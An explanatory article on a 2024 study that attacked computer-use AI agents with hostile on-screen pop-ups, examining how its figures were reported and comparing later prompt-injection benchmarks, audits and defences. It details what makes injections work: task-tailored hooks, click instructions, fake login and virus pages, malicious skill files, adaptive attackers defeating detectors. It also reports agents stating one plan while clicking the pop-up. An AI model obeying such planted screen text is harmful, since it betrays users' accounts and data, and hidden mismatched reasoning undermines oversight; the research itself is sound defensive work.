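# Yanzhe Zhang's pop-up attack study and the safety of releasing computer-use agents

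## Computer-use agents and the reception of the pop-up paper

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task by looking at a screen and clicking, typing and scrolling. Researchers also call it a GUI agent, after the graphical user interface, meaning the buttons, menus and text fields on the screen. A user might ask one to order groceries, fill in a form or change a browser setting, and the agent works through the steps alone. Because it uses the same interface as a person, developers do not have to build a special connection for each program. This also exposes the agent to everything else on the screen, including advertisements, fake warnings and messages from strangers.

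In November 2024, Zhang, Yu and Yang published *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, an experiment on that exposure. They placed hostile pop-ups on the screens of agents built on five commercial models. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. AI companies were then beginning to release such agents to the public. How far the result counts against releasing them depends on what the 86% measures, which some of the summaries that spread the figure left out.

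### How the agents work

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, decides each of the agent's actions. Software around the model captures the screen, sends the image to the model with the user's request, and turns the model's answer into a mouse movement or a keystroke. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides this cycle into perception, reasoning and action. First, the software adds a screenshot to the model's context, the text and images it works from. The model then writes out its reasoning about the next step, using the current screenshot along with earlier screenshots and actions. It issues a click, a scroll or some typing, and the cycle repeats with a new screenshot until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

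Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes how the company trained Claude to count pixels accurately, so that it can work out how far across and down to move the cursor to click a button. Anthropic used a few simple programs for the training, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept the model off the internet for safety reasons. Claude quickly generalised to other software, but this stage of training gave it no practice with live web pages and their advertising. Claude also sees the screen as a series of screenshots, so it can miss a notification that appears and disappears between two of them, though every screenshot includes a pop-up that stays open.

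The first agents were not very capable. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of tasks in October 2024, and OpenAI's model reached 38.1% three months later, while people complete a little over 70%. These baselines matter for any study of attacks, because an agent that fails most tasks without interference has few successes for an attack to prevent.

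Agents also differ in what they receive. A screenshot agent gets only the image and must answer with a position on it. A Set-of-Mark agent gets the image with a numbered tag on each clickable item, plus a text list of those items, and can answer with a number. The list comes from the accessibility tree, the text description of on-screen elements that software provides for screen readers. With numbered tags, the model doesn't have to find the exact spot, which is difficult, and in 2024 agents with the extra text outperformed those without it. But many programs support the accessibility tree poorly, and reading it takes a long time when several applications are open. Zhang and colleagues observed that the field was therefore moving towards screenshots alone. Claude's computer use and OpenAI's Operator both work that way. A hostile pop-up reaches a screenshot agent only as part of the image,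 but a Set-of-Mark agent may also receive it as a line in the list.

### Why acting on the screen exposes an agent

Prompt injection means placing text or images in material that an AI reads to make it follow a third party's instructions instead of the user's. When Anthropic released computer use, it named prompt injection as a concern because Claude interprets screenshots from computers connected to the internet, and those screenshots may contain such instructions.

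In conventional software, a programmer decides in advance which inputs count as commands. A vision-language model has no equally firm boundary. The user's request and text in an image on a web page enter the same context, and the model has to infer which to act on. Training can make it favour the user, but this learned tendency can fail. When it fails in a chatbot, the immediate result is a bad answer, but an agent may click, download or send something before anyone has checked.

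Telling agents to ignore all on-screen text would not solve the problem, because they need much of it. Legitimate websites tell visitors to press a button to continue or to accept the terms before paying. One of the defences Zhang and colleagues tried was to tell the agent to ignore any on-screen instructions to click, and they noted that an agent that obeyed might also ignore harmless and useful instructions.

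Researchers call an attack environmental injection when the hostile material sits in the web page, app or screen where the agent is working. The attacker needs no access to the user's machine and can simply buy advertising space or send an email with an image in it. Distraction is a broader term for any content that pulls an agent off its task, whether or not anyone meant harm. An ordinary sales banner can distract an agent, but the pop-ups in the 2024 experiment also contained instructions written for the agent to follow.

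### The authors and the path to publication

Yanzhe Zhang, the first author, is a doctoral student in computer science at the Georgia Institute of Technology, advised by Diyi Yang of Stanford University. Zhang's earlier research was on continual learning, in which a language model learns one task after another and carries knowledge between them, and on making language models more robust. The remaining author, Tao Yu of the University of Hong Kong, had helped create OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks in the study.

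Anthropic opened computer use to developers as a public beta on 22 October 2024. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature experimental and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Anthropic's models at the time needed only the second of its internal safety levels, and the company judged it better to start dealing with the problems of computer use at that stage than to introduce the ability in a model that posed much more serious risks.

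The preprint came out on 4 November, thirteen days after the beta. Zhang and colleagues ran their detailed variations of the attack before Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the new model appears only in their main comparison. They tested the attack in the benchmarks' own agent frameworks rather than in a product with a company's protections.

OpenAI followed with Operator on 23 January 2025, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. *Introducing Operator* (2025) described it as a research preview, and in July 2025 OpenAI integrated it into ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent". The pop-up paper's results do not cover Operator, which had not been released when the preprint appeared.

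Zhang and colleagues revised the paper in May 2025, the month in which the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) sent out acceptance decisions for its annual meeting and collected final versions. The meeting took place in Vienna that summer. The paper appears on pages 8387 to 8401 of the long-papers volume of the proceedings, with a link to the code.

ACL is the main professional society for research on language and computing, and its annual meeting is among the field's most selective venues. According to ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025), the 2025 meeting drew more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,699 for the main conference, about one in five. Another 1,392 went into *Findings*, a companion publication for papers the organisers consider worth publishing but do not select for the main programme. The pop-up paper was in the main conference as a long paper, a category that ACL Rolling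 Review, the society's shared reviewing system, reserves for substantial, original and completed work of up to eight pages. ACL Rolling Review rejects any submission that lacks a limitations section.

Reviewing is double-blind, so reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names, although authors may post a signed preprint beforehand, as these three did. Acceptance means that specialists found the method sound enough and the result interesting enough to publish. It does not mean that anyone repeated the experiment or that the reviewers certified the security of a commercial product. The changes they requested are not public, because the call for papers for ACL's 63rd Annual Meeting specified that reviews would stay private.

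### Press and scholarly reception

Press coverage began within the month. TechTalks' *Adversarial pop-ups trick AI agents into clicking malicious links* discussed the study alongside Anthropic's new feature and reports that Google was working on something similar. The article emphasized that people, unlike the agents, have mostly learned to ignore such pop-ups, and concluded that designers would need new principles for websites that AI agents visit. It qualified the results, reporting success rates above 80% "on some tests".

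Shorter notices of the paper left out more detail. *Attacking Vision-Language Agents via Pop-ups*, an entry in the weekly paper digest of the AI education site DAIR.AI, condensed the abstract into one sentence, which gave an attack success rate of 86% and a 47% decrease in task success and said that basic defences do not work. The natural language processing group at Ohio State University lists the paper by Zhang and colleagues in its catalogue of research on GUI agents, with a summary that mentions "high attack success rates" but gives no figures.

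The paper became a standard reference among researchers for the hazard of pop-ups. Later benchmark designers have cited it as a test of whether agents click on them, and have treated this as one of several hazards, along with other traps on the page and harmful requests from users. That seems fair, because the experiment measures one behaviour closely and does not try to survey everything that can go wrong.

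Zhang has continued to study attacks on agents. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines a malicious agent that draws private information out of another agent over several turns of conversation. The method alternates between improving the attack and improving the defence, each in response to the other. The pop-up study, by contrast, used a fixed design for its pop-ups and did not try to optimise their wording. *Building and Stress-Testing Robust AI Agent Systems for Real-World Deployment* (Zhang, 2026), a thesis proposal scheduled for May 2026, presents both studies as evidence of emerging risks in agents and proposes a framework for studying the underlying reliability problems. It restates the pop-up finding but omits the percentage.

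### How the figures travelled

The paper's abstract describes the 86% as an average and as "the frequency of the agent clicking the pop-ups". The sentence in the DAIR.AI digest omits both qualifications, so a reader could easily mistake the number for the share of tasks that an attacker ruined, or the share of users who would come to harm. The researchers measured clicks per step. Each time the agent looked at a screen with a pop-up, they recorded whether its next action was a click on that pop-up. The test software discarded these clicks, so the "malicious links" in the TechTalks headline led nowhere.

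The average covers five models in three settings, and the fifteen results range from 62% to 100%. It is weighted towards the higher rates because ten of the fifteen come from OSWorld, where the agents clicked the pop-ups far more often than on VisualWebArena, the study's other benchmark, which uses website tasks. The average also should not be quoted as the rate for any single model. GPT-4o, the best known of the five at the time, averaged 83% over its three settings, and Gemini 1.5 averaged 80%.

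The 47% decrease in task success is relative, not a drop of 47 percentage points. Across the same fifteen combinations, the agents completed only about 35% of their tasks without pop-ups and about 18% with them.

TechTalks reported that an attacker did not need to know the user's original request, the position of the pop-up or how the agent worked. The revised paper contradicts the first of these claims. In it, Zhang and colleagues call the user's request "essential" to the words that catch the agent's attention, and report that the attack success rate fell by 61% in relative terms when the attacker had to guess the request from what was on the screen. TechTalks was using the first version of the preprint, so later changes in wording may explain some of the discrepancy. The data do support its account in one case, a screenshot agent running GPT-4 Turbo, which clicked a generic virus warning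 almost as often as a pop-up tailored to the task. The Set-of-Mark agents were much less susceptible to the warning. An advertiser on the open web would not normally know what a user has just typed to an agent, so the 86% figure applies to an unusually well-informed attacker.

TechTalks agrees with Zhang and co-authors that the attacker largely does not need the pop-up's position. The paper's results support this for Set-of-Mark agents, which can read the pop-up's number off its tag. The claim needs more caution for screenshot agents, the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI later sold. With the GPT-4 Turbo screenshot agent, the attack success rate fell from 93% to 11% when the pop-up no longer included its coordinates.

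## What the pop-up experiment did and found

The attacker in the experiment has one aim, to get the agent to click an image on the screen. Zhang and colleagues considered attackers who buy advertising slots, send phishing messages with a clickable picture, or exploit website flaws that let them run a script in visitors' browsers and change what the page shows.

Most earlier attacks on agents were hidden from people, using methods such as invisible text in a web page or changes to an image too slight to notice. The pop-ups in this study are conspicuous, but a person could still have finished the task on the same screen, so Zhang and colleagues thought an agent should manage it too. They also argued that an attack need not escape human notice if the agent works with little or no supervision. That reasoning holds for an unattended agent but is weaker for a product whose users are expected to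 watch, because they might spot a large, suspicious pop-up.

### Design

Each pop-up had up to four parts. The attention hook was a few words meant to attract the agent's attention. By default, a language model condensed the user's request into this hook so that the pop-up would seem relevant to the task. The instruction told the agent where to click, and an information banner along the bottom made the pop-up look like a button. For Set-of-Mark agents, a text description repeated the hook and the instruction in the list of on-screen items.

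In this default version, the attacker knew the user's request, the exact position of the pop-up and how the agent's software worked. In later runs, the attacker lacked parts of that knowledge.

The test software looked for empty space on the screen and, if there was enough, drew a pop-up at a random place within it. The pop-up therefore covered nothing the agent needed, and the agent could have carried on with its task. Because the software discarded clicks on the pop-up, an agent that clicked stayed where it was and could click another pop-up at every later step. This inflates the count of clicks in a way that a real attack would not. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a later benchmark, uses pop-ups that the agent can close, because fixed designs that often cannot be dismissed make the test less realistic.

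The OSWorld part had 50 easy tasks, such as reopening a closed browser tab, with a limit of 15 steps each. The researchers chose them from tasks completed in an earlier run without attacks. The VisualWebArena part had 72 easy tasks with a limit of 30 steps each. The five models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one from June 2024 and the one released with computer use that October. Each model ran as both a screenshot agent and a Set-of-Mark agent on OSWorld, but only as a Set-of-Mark agent on VisualWebArena.

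### Clicks and lost tasks

The 86% average combines click rates of 92.7% on OSWorld and 73.1% on VisualWebArena. The October Claude did about as badly as the rest, even though Anthropic had trained it to use a computer. Its click rates were 96.0% as a screenshot agent on OSWorld, 94.8% as a Set-of-Mark agent on OSWorld, and 76.8% on VisualWebArena.

The effect on task success was much less uniform. The overall drop of 47% combines a relative fall of 81% on OSWorld, where mean task success went from 25.4% to 4.8%, and one of 14% on VisualWebArena, where it went from 53.3% to 45.8%. The October Claude completed 36 of the 72 VisualWebArena tasks without pop-ups and 35 with them, even though it clicked the pop-up in more than three-quarters of the steps that had one.

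Most of this difference comes from the number of steps available. A discarded click only uses up one step. If a pop-up appears at every step, an agent that clicks it 73% of the time has about eight useful steps out of 30. Zhang and colleagues found that agents can finish more than half of the VisualWebArena tasks within five. With a click rate of 92.7% and a limit of 15 steps, an agent has about one useful step. OSWorld tasks also start further from the goal, and more than half of them ended only when the agent ran out of steps.

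Zhang and colleagues consider task success a poor guide to the danger, because a real click might open a hostile site or download malware, which would be much harder for an agent to undo than a wasted step. They are right that a click could do this, but a hostile page would still have to get the agent to do something further, and a downloaded program would still have to run, and the experiment stopped before either point.

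### What the attacker has to know

The researchers changed one part of the pop-up at a time to find out which parts mattered. They did this only with GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. The table shows how often the agent clicked the pop-up, as a share of the steps in which one appeared. It includes runs in which the agent's own instructions warned against pop-ups.

| Condition | OSWorld, screenshot agent | OSWorld, Set-of-Mark agent | VisualWebArena, Set-of-Mark agent |
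|---|---|---|---|
| Default pop-up, full information | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| User's request guessed from the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| Generic virus alert | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Position of the pop-up not given | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Labelled as an advertisement | 66.5% | 77.9% | 56.7% |
| Pop-up at half size | 87.4% | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| Blank pop-up | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Agent told to ignore pop-ups | 95.9% | 93.4% | 60.3% |
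| Agent also told to ignore clicking instructions | 52.0% | 72.3% | 60.2% |

Agents almost never clicked a blank pop-up, so it was the text that led them to click. But GPT-4o still completed fewer tasks when blank pop-ups were on the screen. Of 72 VisualWebArena tasks, it completed 46 with no pop-ups, 38 with blank pop-ups that it never clicked, and 33 under the full attack. Clutter on the screen may therefore account for eight of the thirteen lost tasks, although some of this could be chance, since the comparison uses only one set of tasks.

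The guessed request is the line of the table most relevant to a real attacker. In this condition, a language model saw the text of the screen, but not the user's request, and wrote a hook of a few words. The click rate fell to 54% and 34% on OSWorld and to 8% on VisualWebArena, where the conditions are closest to those an advertiser on a website would face. Zhang and colleagues still regard these rates as considerable. They point out that their guess was crude, and that an attacker with a browsing history or a user profile might guess better. *LaSM* (2025), which proposes a defence and tests it on open models, also found that pop-ups related to the user's request misled the models more.

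The screenshot agent apparently clicked the virus alert to deal with the virus before continuing the task. Set-of-Mark agents, which also receive the alert as text, clicked it less often. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training on text had taught the models to avoid such alerts, but they could not check this because all five models are closed.

The advertisement label replaced the wording that made the pop-up look like a button. It helped the screenshot agent most, but that agent still clicked the pop-up in two-thirds of the steps. Real advertising notices are usually in small print, so rules that require them would probably protect agents less than this label did.

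The agents wrote out their reasoning before each action, and the researchers read this reasoning for 50 successful attacks on each type of agent on OSWorld. In roughly nine in ten, the agent mentioned the position or tag number supplied in the pop-up. Screenshot agents also often referred to the fake button, while Set-of-Mark agents more often repeated the hook. In some cases the agent did not mention the pop-up in its reasoning. One agent, working on an airline's website, wrote that it would click the departure city field but then followed the pop-up's instruction on where to click.

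The attack tended to fail when the agent treated the task as finished, when the answer to the user's question was already visible on the page, or when the request named a familiar tool such as a command-line terminal. Starting the attack only after the seventh step, when the agent had earlier steps without pop-ups in its history, lowered the click rate on OSWorld to 80.4% for the screenshot agent and 88.1% for the Set-of-Mark agent.

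### Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups

The simplest defence, a sentence in the agent's standing instructions telling it to ignore pop-ups, made almost no difference. Adding that the agent should also ignore on-screen instructions to click cut the average click rate by a quarter, with nearly all of the reduction on OSWorld. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested the shorter prompt on a small open model and found that it gave no protection.

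Repeating the warning at every step worked far better. The researchers tried this only with the GPT-4 Turbo screenshot agent on OSWorld, where the click rate dropped from 93.3% to 5.9%. That is a much larger effect than the abstract suggests when it calls basic defences ineffective. Yet the agent still clicked a pop-up at least once in 16 of the 50 tasks (32%), and a small rewording of the pop-up raised this to 22 tasks (44%). The difference is not large for a sample of 50, but a determined attacker would search systematically for a better wording, which the researchers had not done.

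The defended agent also completed only 8% of its tasks, compared with 18% when there were neither pop-ups nor warnings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on safety may have made the agent worse at planning and navigating the screen. They did not report a run with warnings but no pop-ups, which would have shown how much of the drop the warnings caused.

### How small rates add up

A click rate of 5.9% per step and a rate of 32% per task can both be true because an agent takes many steps. Suppose the chance of a click is *p* at each step and the steps are independent of one another. The chance of getting through *n* steps without a click is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one click is

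1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an agent has a 5% chance of clicking a pop-up at each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 54% chance of clicking at least once in 15 steps. At 1% per step, the chance is still 14%. If one click can install malware or give away a password, the user needs to know the rate per task, because a low rate per step can be misleading.

The formula is only a rough guide because the steps of a task are not independent. For the defended agent, it gives about 60% over 15 steps, nearly twice what the researchers observed. Some tasks ended before the fifteenth step, and screens without enough empty space got no pop-up. Some requests are also much easier to exploit than others, and an agent that has clicked once is likely to click again when it sees much the same screen, so clicks are concentrated in a few tasks. If every task has 15 steps with a pop-up and the agent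 clicks in 5% of all steps, the share of tasks with a click could be anywhere from 5%, if the agent clicks at every step of the same few tasks, to 75%, if it never clicks more than once in a task.

A US government test of the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same problem. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five kinds of prompt injection, and repeating each one 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The formula gives almost 100% for 25 attempts at 57%. An average rate hides that some attacks were much harder than others. The rate per task has to come from counting tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did.

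### From the experiment to a released agent

An advertiser does not know the user's request, might not control where the advertisement appears, and might have to label it. The experiment imposed these limits separately. Nobody measured the click rate when the attacker had neither the request nor control over the position, and there is no sound way to calculate it from the separate figures.

The way the study delivered the pop-ups also helped the attacker. As Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AdInject*, the software changed what the agent saw, not the web page itself. They placed real advertisements in the page and assumed the attacker did not know the user's request. Under those conditions, a GPT-4o agent clicked the pop-up that guessed at the request in only 4% of tasks and the virus alert in 21%, though it clicked far more often when they used different wording of their own.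 The low rates for a less informed attacker may therefore be due as much to the particular pop-ups as to the missing information.

Zhang and colleagues write that people would typically recognise and ignore such pop-ups, but they did not test this. Other research gives mixed support. In a 2008 experiment described in NC State's *New Study Highlights Risk of Fake Popup Warnings for Internet Users*, students clicked "OK" on fake warnings 63% of the time, but those warnings closely imitated real Windows messages and were more convincing than the pop-ups here. Two later studies compared people with agents on deceptive website designs, such as extras added to a shopping basket. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, found that the designs succeeded with people 31% of the time and with agents about 60% to 79% of the time. In *SusBench* (2025), people avoided 67.5% of the designs and the best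 agent avoided 68.3%. People would probably click on pop-ups this crude less than 86% of the time, but how much less is unknown.

The agents ran in research software, so the results also do not give a rate for any product. Even for the October Claude, the study reports only three rates, all under the default attack. The experiment does establish that the models themselves, including one already offered for computer use, had little resistance to a plain instruction on the screen. Any protection in a released agent would have to come from further training or from something outside the model.

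Zhang and colleagues concluded that deploying such agents still carried significant risks. They recommended training models before deployment to ignore this kind of content and prioritise legitimate instructions, much as employers train staff to recognise phishing emails. They also recommended that people oversee agents' work carefully. The study tested neither measure. Supervision reduces the independence that makes an agent useful, and the airline example suggests that a supervisor would have to check where the agent is about to click as well as read its stated plan.

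## Other experiments with hostile and distracting pages

Researchers have exposed agents to many kinds of unwelcome content and reported success rates from 0% to almost 100%. The studies differ in whether a person could see the content, whether it was meant to do harm, and what counted as a success. In the 2024 study, the pop-ups were visible and hostile, and a single click counted as a success.

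### Hidden attacks and harmless distractions

Three studies from the months before the pop-up paper designed their experiments differently. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, altered images on web pages too slightly for a person to notice. This method often requires access to the internals of the model or a similar one. Yang, Ci and Shou (2025), in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, add that such attacks transfer poorly between models. A visible pop-up is less limited because its text can work on any model that can read it.

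Liao and colleagues (2024) hid form fields in web pages to collect private details that the agent was entering for the user. They called this an environmental injection attack (EIA). When Yang and colleagues repeated it against a GPT-4o agent, it succeeded in about 42% of steps. That agent first chose where to act from a screenshot, then looked for the same item in a text list that gave no positions. When the list contained two similar fields, the agent could not reliably tell the real one from the hidden one. This weakness came from the agent's software as much as from the model, and an agent that works only from screenshots should not have it.

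In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested agents without an attacker. They showed the agents ordinary content unrelated to the task, such as advertisements, and counted how often it distracted them. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment, pop-up advertisements distracted GPT-4o in 17% to 27% of cases. They left out the search pages because Ma and colleagues had marked every click on a sponsored result as a mistake, even when the link led to the site the user wanted. Researchers studying an attack can check whether the attacker's goal was achieved, but without an attacker they have to decide for themselves what the agent should have done.

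A written warning also worked better against distracting advertisements than against hostile pop-ups. It cut GPT-4o's errors with advertisements by 40% to 63% in relative terms, but its clicks on the hostile pop-ups by only 8%. This is probably because only the hostile pop-ups told the agent what to do.

### Interruptions without an attacker

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, tested everyday disturbances on a larger scale. They added nine kinds to the 369 tasks of OSWorld, including pop-ups like those from messaging software, a changed screen resolution and a lost network connection. The best existing agent, built on the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.2% of tasks without disturbances and 10.3% with pop-ups, which lowered its score more than any other disturbance. It sometimes clicked the pop-ups even when they did not cover the button it needed.

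The figures for commercial models are less informative because the test software probably suited these models badly. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 5.4% to 1.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 4.2% to 1.4%, but an older Claude had done far better on OSWorld in 2024. Sun and colleagues also retrained the UI-TARS model on disturbed screens and added a second model to watch for changes, which raised its success rate with pop-ups to 21.5%. They drew the training tasks from the benchmark, so some of this gain may come from familiarity with it.

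A benchmark like this estimates an agent's average performance in conditions that users will meet even without an attacker, and that do not change in response to the agent. An attacker can search for the page and wording on which the agent does worst, and keep trying. The drop from 24.2% to 10.3% is therefore a serious reliability problem, but it cannot be used to estimate how often attacks from hostile pages would succeed.

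### From a click to a completed harm

Cao and colleagues (2025) built VPI-Bench, a set of 306 tests on copies of five services, including Amazon and Booking. Its pop-ups, emails and chat messages openly state the attacker's task. Cao and colleagues counted attempts separately from completed attacks.

Haichuan Zhang and colleagues, a separate group at the University of Utah, ran 57 of the VPI-Bench pop-up cases three times each on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, as part of their AdaptiveVPI benchmark. The agent tried to follow the pop-up in 98.8% of runs but completed the attacker's task in only 35.1%. This result is for a browser agent, which also reads a list of on-screen items, as a Set-of-Mark agent does.

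The length of the task explains nearly all of the gap. The agent completed 59 of the 63 runs in which it only had to upload a file, but just one of the 108 in which it also had to delete or edit one. It failed the longer tasks because it lacked the skill to finish them, not because it became suspicious halfway through. A more capable but equally obedient model would have done more damage, so a low rate of completed attacks can reflect incompetence rather than safety. But counting only attempts would have overstated the completed harm almost threefold.

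Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, found a similar gap with eight models on nine simulated websites. They checked the site at the end of each run for an unauthorised change, such as a sent message or an altered setting. Across all models, agents acted on a hostile pop-up in 52.4% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 17.1%. For GPT-4o, one of the models in the 2024 study, the figures were 83.3% and 42.3%.

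Two much newer models behaved differently. GPT-6.1 Sol responded to each kind of hostile page content in at most 5.4% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3%. But when the attacker could add text to the user's request, the attack succeeded about a third of the time with each model. The models had apparently learned to treat page content as untrusted, which did not protect them when the hostile text was in the user's request.

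### The Saban audit

In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), Nicholas Saban of the AI testing company Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether published attacks still worked on newer commercial models. Saban wrote the attacks by hand from descriptions in earlier papers and ran them on eight purpose-built websites. On multi-step tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 followed none of the attacks in 140 runs, which puts the true success rate for this set of attacks below about 2.6%.

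The count excludes a banking task whose expected answer had gone out of date. Each model stopped early once on that task, after a false notice that the work was already done. Including the task makes the result 2 of 158. GPT-5.4 also ran out of steps in all ten of its email runs in one part of the test, so not every run shows a capable agent resisting an attack.

To find out where the resistance came from, Saban varied the agent's standing instructions. He gave the agent no safety advice in one version, warned it that all page content was untrusted in another, and told it to follow any instructions or notices on the page in a third. Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks and completed all their tasks under every version. Sonnet 4 came closest to failing under the third, when it copied the format of a fake notice but used placeholders instead of real data. Saban concludes that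 the resistance comes from the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and not from its prompt.

This is the opposite of the 2024 result, in which the models lacked resistance and adding a sentence to the prompt did not make them resistant. But the evidence is thin. Each model had 24 runs across four versions of the prompt, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected, and Saban did not test the variations on GPT-5.4.

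The part of the audit closest to the pop-up paper uses pop-ups from VPI-Bench, not those of the original study. The two models took a step towards the attacker's goal in 1 of 30 runs. Saban describes this class of attack as effectively shut, but that goes too far. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval goes from roughly 0.1% to 17%. Saban's test also would not have counted a click that led nowhere, whereas the 2024 study measured only whether the agent clicked.

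When the hostile text was in an email or a chat message, the models took such a step in 5 of 20 runs. Most of these attempts ended at a real login page that the agent could not get past. An attacker with a fake login page might have got further.

The same models did far worse as coding agents. These agents can load skill files, which are instruction documents that developers share, and Saban wrote malicious ones. The most effective type of file succeeded in all 40 runs with Sonnet 4.6, and another type succeeded in 79 of 100 with GPT-5.4. Those were the best of several attacks, which averaged 33% and 67% respectively. Skill files are also supposed to contain instructions, so they are a harder case than a strange notice on a shopping site. Saban answers that in both cases an honest user meets material from a hostile author. Even if skill files are a harder case, a model's record in the browser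 is not a measure of its resistance to prompt injection in general.

Saban attributes the high rates in earlier papers mainly to wording that attackers had optimised by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for each success. A cheap automated attacker, limited to five tries per case, also failed in all 100 of its runs, but Saban does not claim that a better-funded one would fail. Optimised wording does not explain the pop-up paper's results, because Zhang's team did not optimise its wording at all. Changes in the models are the more likely reason for pop-ups.

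### Ordinary-looking requests and adaptive attackers

The main AdaptiveVPI experiment, from November 2026, used everyday pop-ups that prompt the visitor to confirm that they are human, sign in again or allow notifications. The screenshot doesn't show where the button leads. Haichuan Zhang and colleagues counted a compromise when the agent requested the attacker's file, typed into a fake login form or granted a permission.

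Without any defence, the Qwen3-VL-8B browser agent was compromised in 89.3% of runs and the screenshot agent in 92.0%. With the pop-up paper's warning in the prompt, the rates were 91.9% and 98.7%. The higher rates are not good evidence that the warning did harm, since similar warnings from other papers gave much the same results.

These rates probably overstate how effective the attacks are. The page behind each pop-up was a still picture of a website, so the agent could do little except press the button. People also often have to sign in again or prove they are human, and nobody measured how many would have been fooled by these pop-ups.

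The researchers then let an attacker who knew the defence revise each page over as many as ten rounds. The average compromise rate across the defences rose from about 80% with the fixed pages to about 92%. Most of the defences had already failed, so the average could not rise much. The rate rose most where a defence had seemed to work. One detector that inspects screenshots had held compromises of the browser agent to 15.9%, but the adaptive attacker raised this to 80.6%. Nearly all of the detector's earlier alarms had come from a crude measure of the image rather than anything in the request.

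### Worked examples, altered models and false alarms

Yang and colleagues replaced the bare warning with worked examples. Before the task, the agent sees a few screenshots, some with a deceptive pop-up, each followed by a model answer that lists anything risky or distracting and then chooses an action. They tested this with the pop-up paper's attack and its VisualWebArena tasks. Without the examples, GPT-4o clicked the pop-ups at a rate of 58.3%, close to the original 62.1%, and the October 2024 Claude clicked at 61.4%, compared with 76.8% originally. This is the nearest thing to an independent repeat of the 2024 experiment, and it supports the original figure for GPT-4o.

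With the examples, GPT-4o's rate fell to 5.1%, a relative reduction of 91.2%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Examples with different-looking pop-ups worked nearly as well. The rate was 0.3% when the agent looked for risks before planning its action, and 5.7% when it planned first. In one failure where it planned first, the agent decided to click the pop-up, then noted that the pop-up was unusual and justified the click anyway.

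The method was much less effective in AdaptiveVPI. It cut compromises of the screenshot agent from 92.0% to 36.9% on the fixed pages, but the adaptive attacker raised the rate to 69.8%. It did not help the browser agent. The agent seems to have learned from the examples which specific actions to avoid. The examples had demonstrated refusing to enter a password on login pages, and those pages remained the hardest for the adaptive attacker.

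*LaSM*, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, slightly strengthens a band of the successive layers through which a model processes its input. This directs more of the model's attention to the part of the screen that matters. The method needs no retraining but requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a closed commercial model cannot use it. It raised the rate at which the open model Qwen2-VL-7B closed pop-ups related to the user's request from 14.8% to 68.3%.

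Every screen in that test had a pop-up, and closing it was the only right answer, so a model that closed every window would have scored 100%. In a more demanding test, the researchers inserted one pop-up into each of 224 phone tasks that another open model could complete undisturbed. The model then completed 18.8% of them without *LaSM* and 30.4% with it. It closed the pop-up in 41.9% of the tasks, so the change also caused mistakes elsewhere.

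A defence that also blocks genuine login windows, save prompts and cookie notices is of little use. When Haichuan Zhang and colleagues retrained an existing detector on their own attack pages, compromises fell to zero, but the share of harmless pop-ups it wrongly flagged rose from 1.1% with both agents to 38.9% with the screenshot agent and 76.7% with the browser agent. The fall to zero is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers apparently tested the detector on the same fixed pages and did not let an attacker adapt to it.

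### Why the results differ

The table compares the main pop-up results. "Explicit" means the pop-up openly states what the attacker wants the agent to do.

| Study | Model | Pop-up | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up paper | Five commercial models of 2024 | Explicit, fixed | Click, per step | 86% |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Adaptive | Response to the pop-up, per run | 83.3% |
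| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Adaptive | Completed harm, per run | 42.3% |
| Saban | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Explicit, fixed | Step towards the attacker's goal, per run | 1 of 30 |
| Haichuan Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, browser agent | Explicit, fixed | Attempt, per run | 98.8% |
| Haichuan Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, browser agent | Explicit, fixed | Completed harm, per run | 35.1% |
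| Haichuan Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, browser agent | Ordinary-looking, fixed | Completed harm, per run | 89.3% |

The model makes the largest difference. Saban and the Utah group both used explicit pop-ups from VPI-Bench and counted attempts. Saban got 1 of 30 with two recent commercial models, and the Utah group got 98.8% with a small open one. Differences in their test software and in how they detected attempts can hardly explain so wide a gap. Training against this kind of attack is a more plausible cause. Model size alone does not explain the gap, since GPT-4o was a leading commercial model in its day and responded to most pop-ups.

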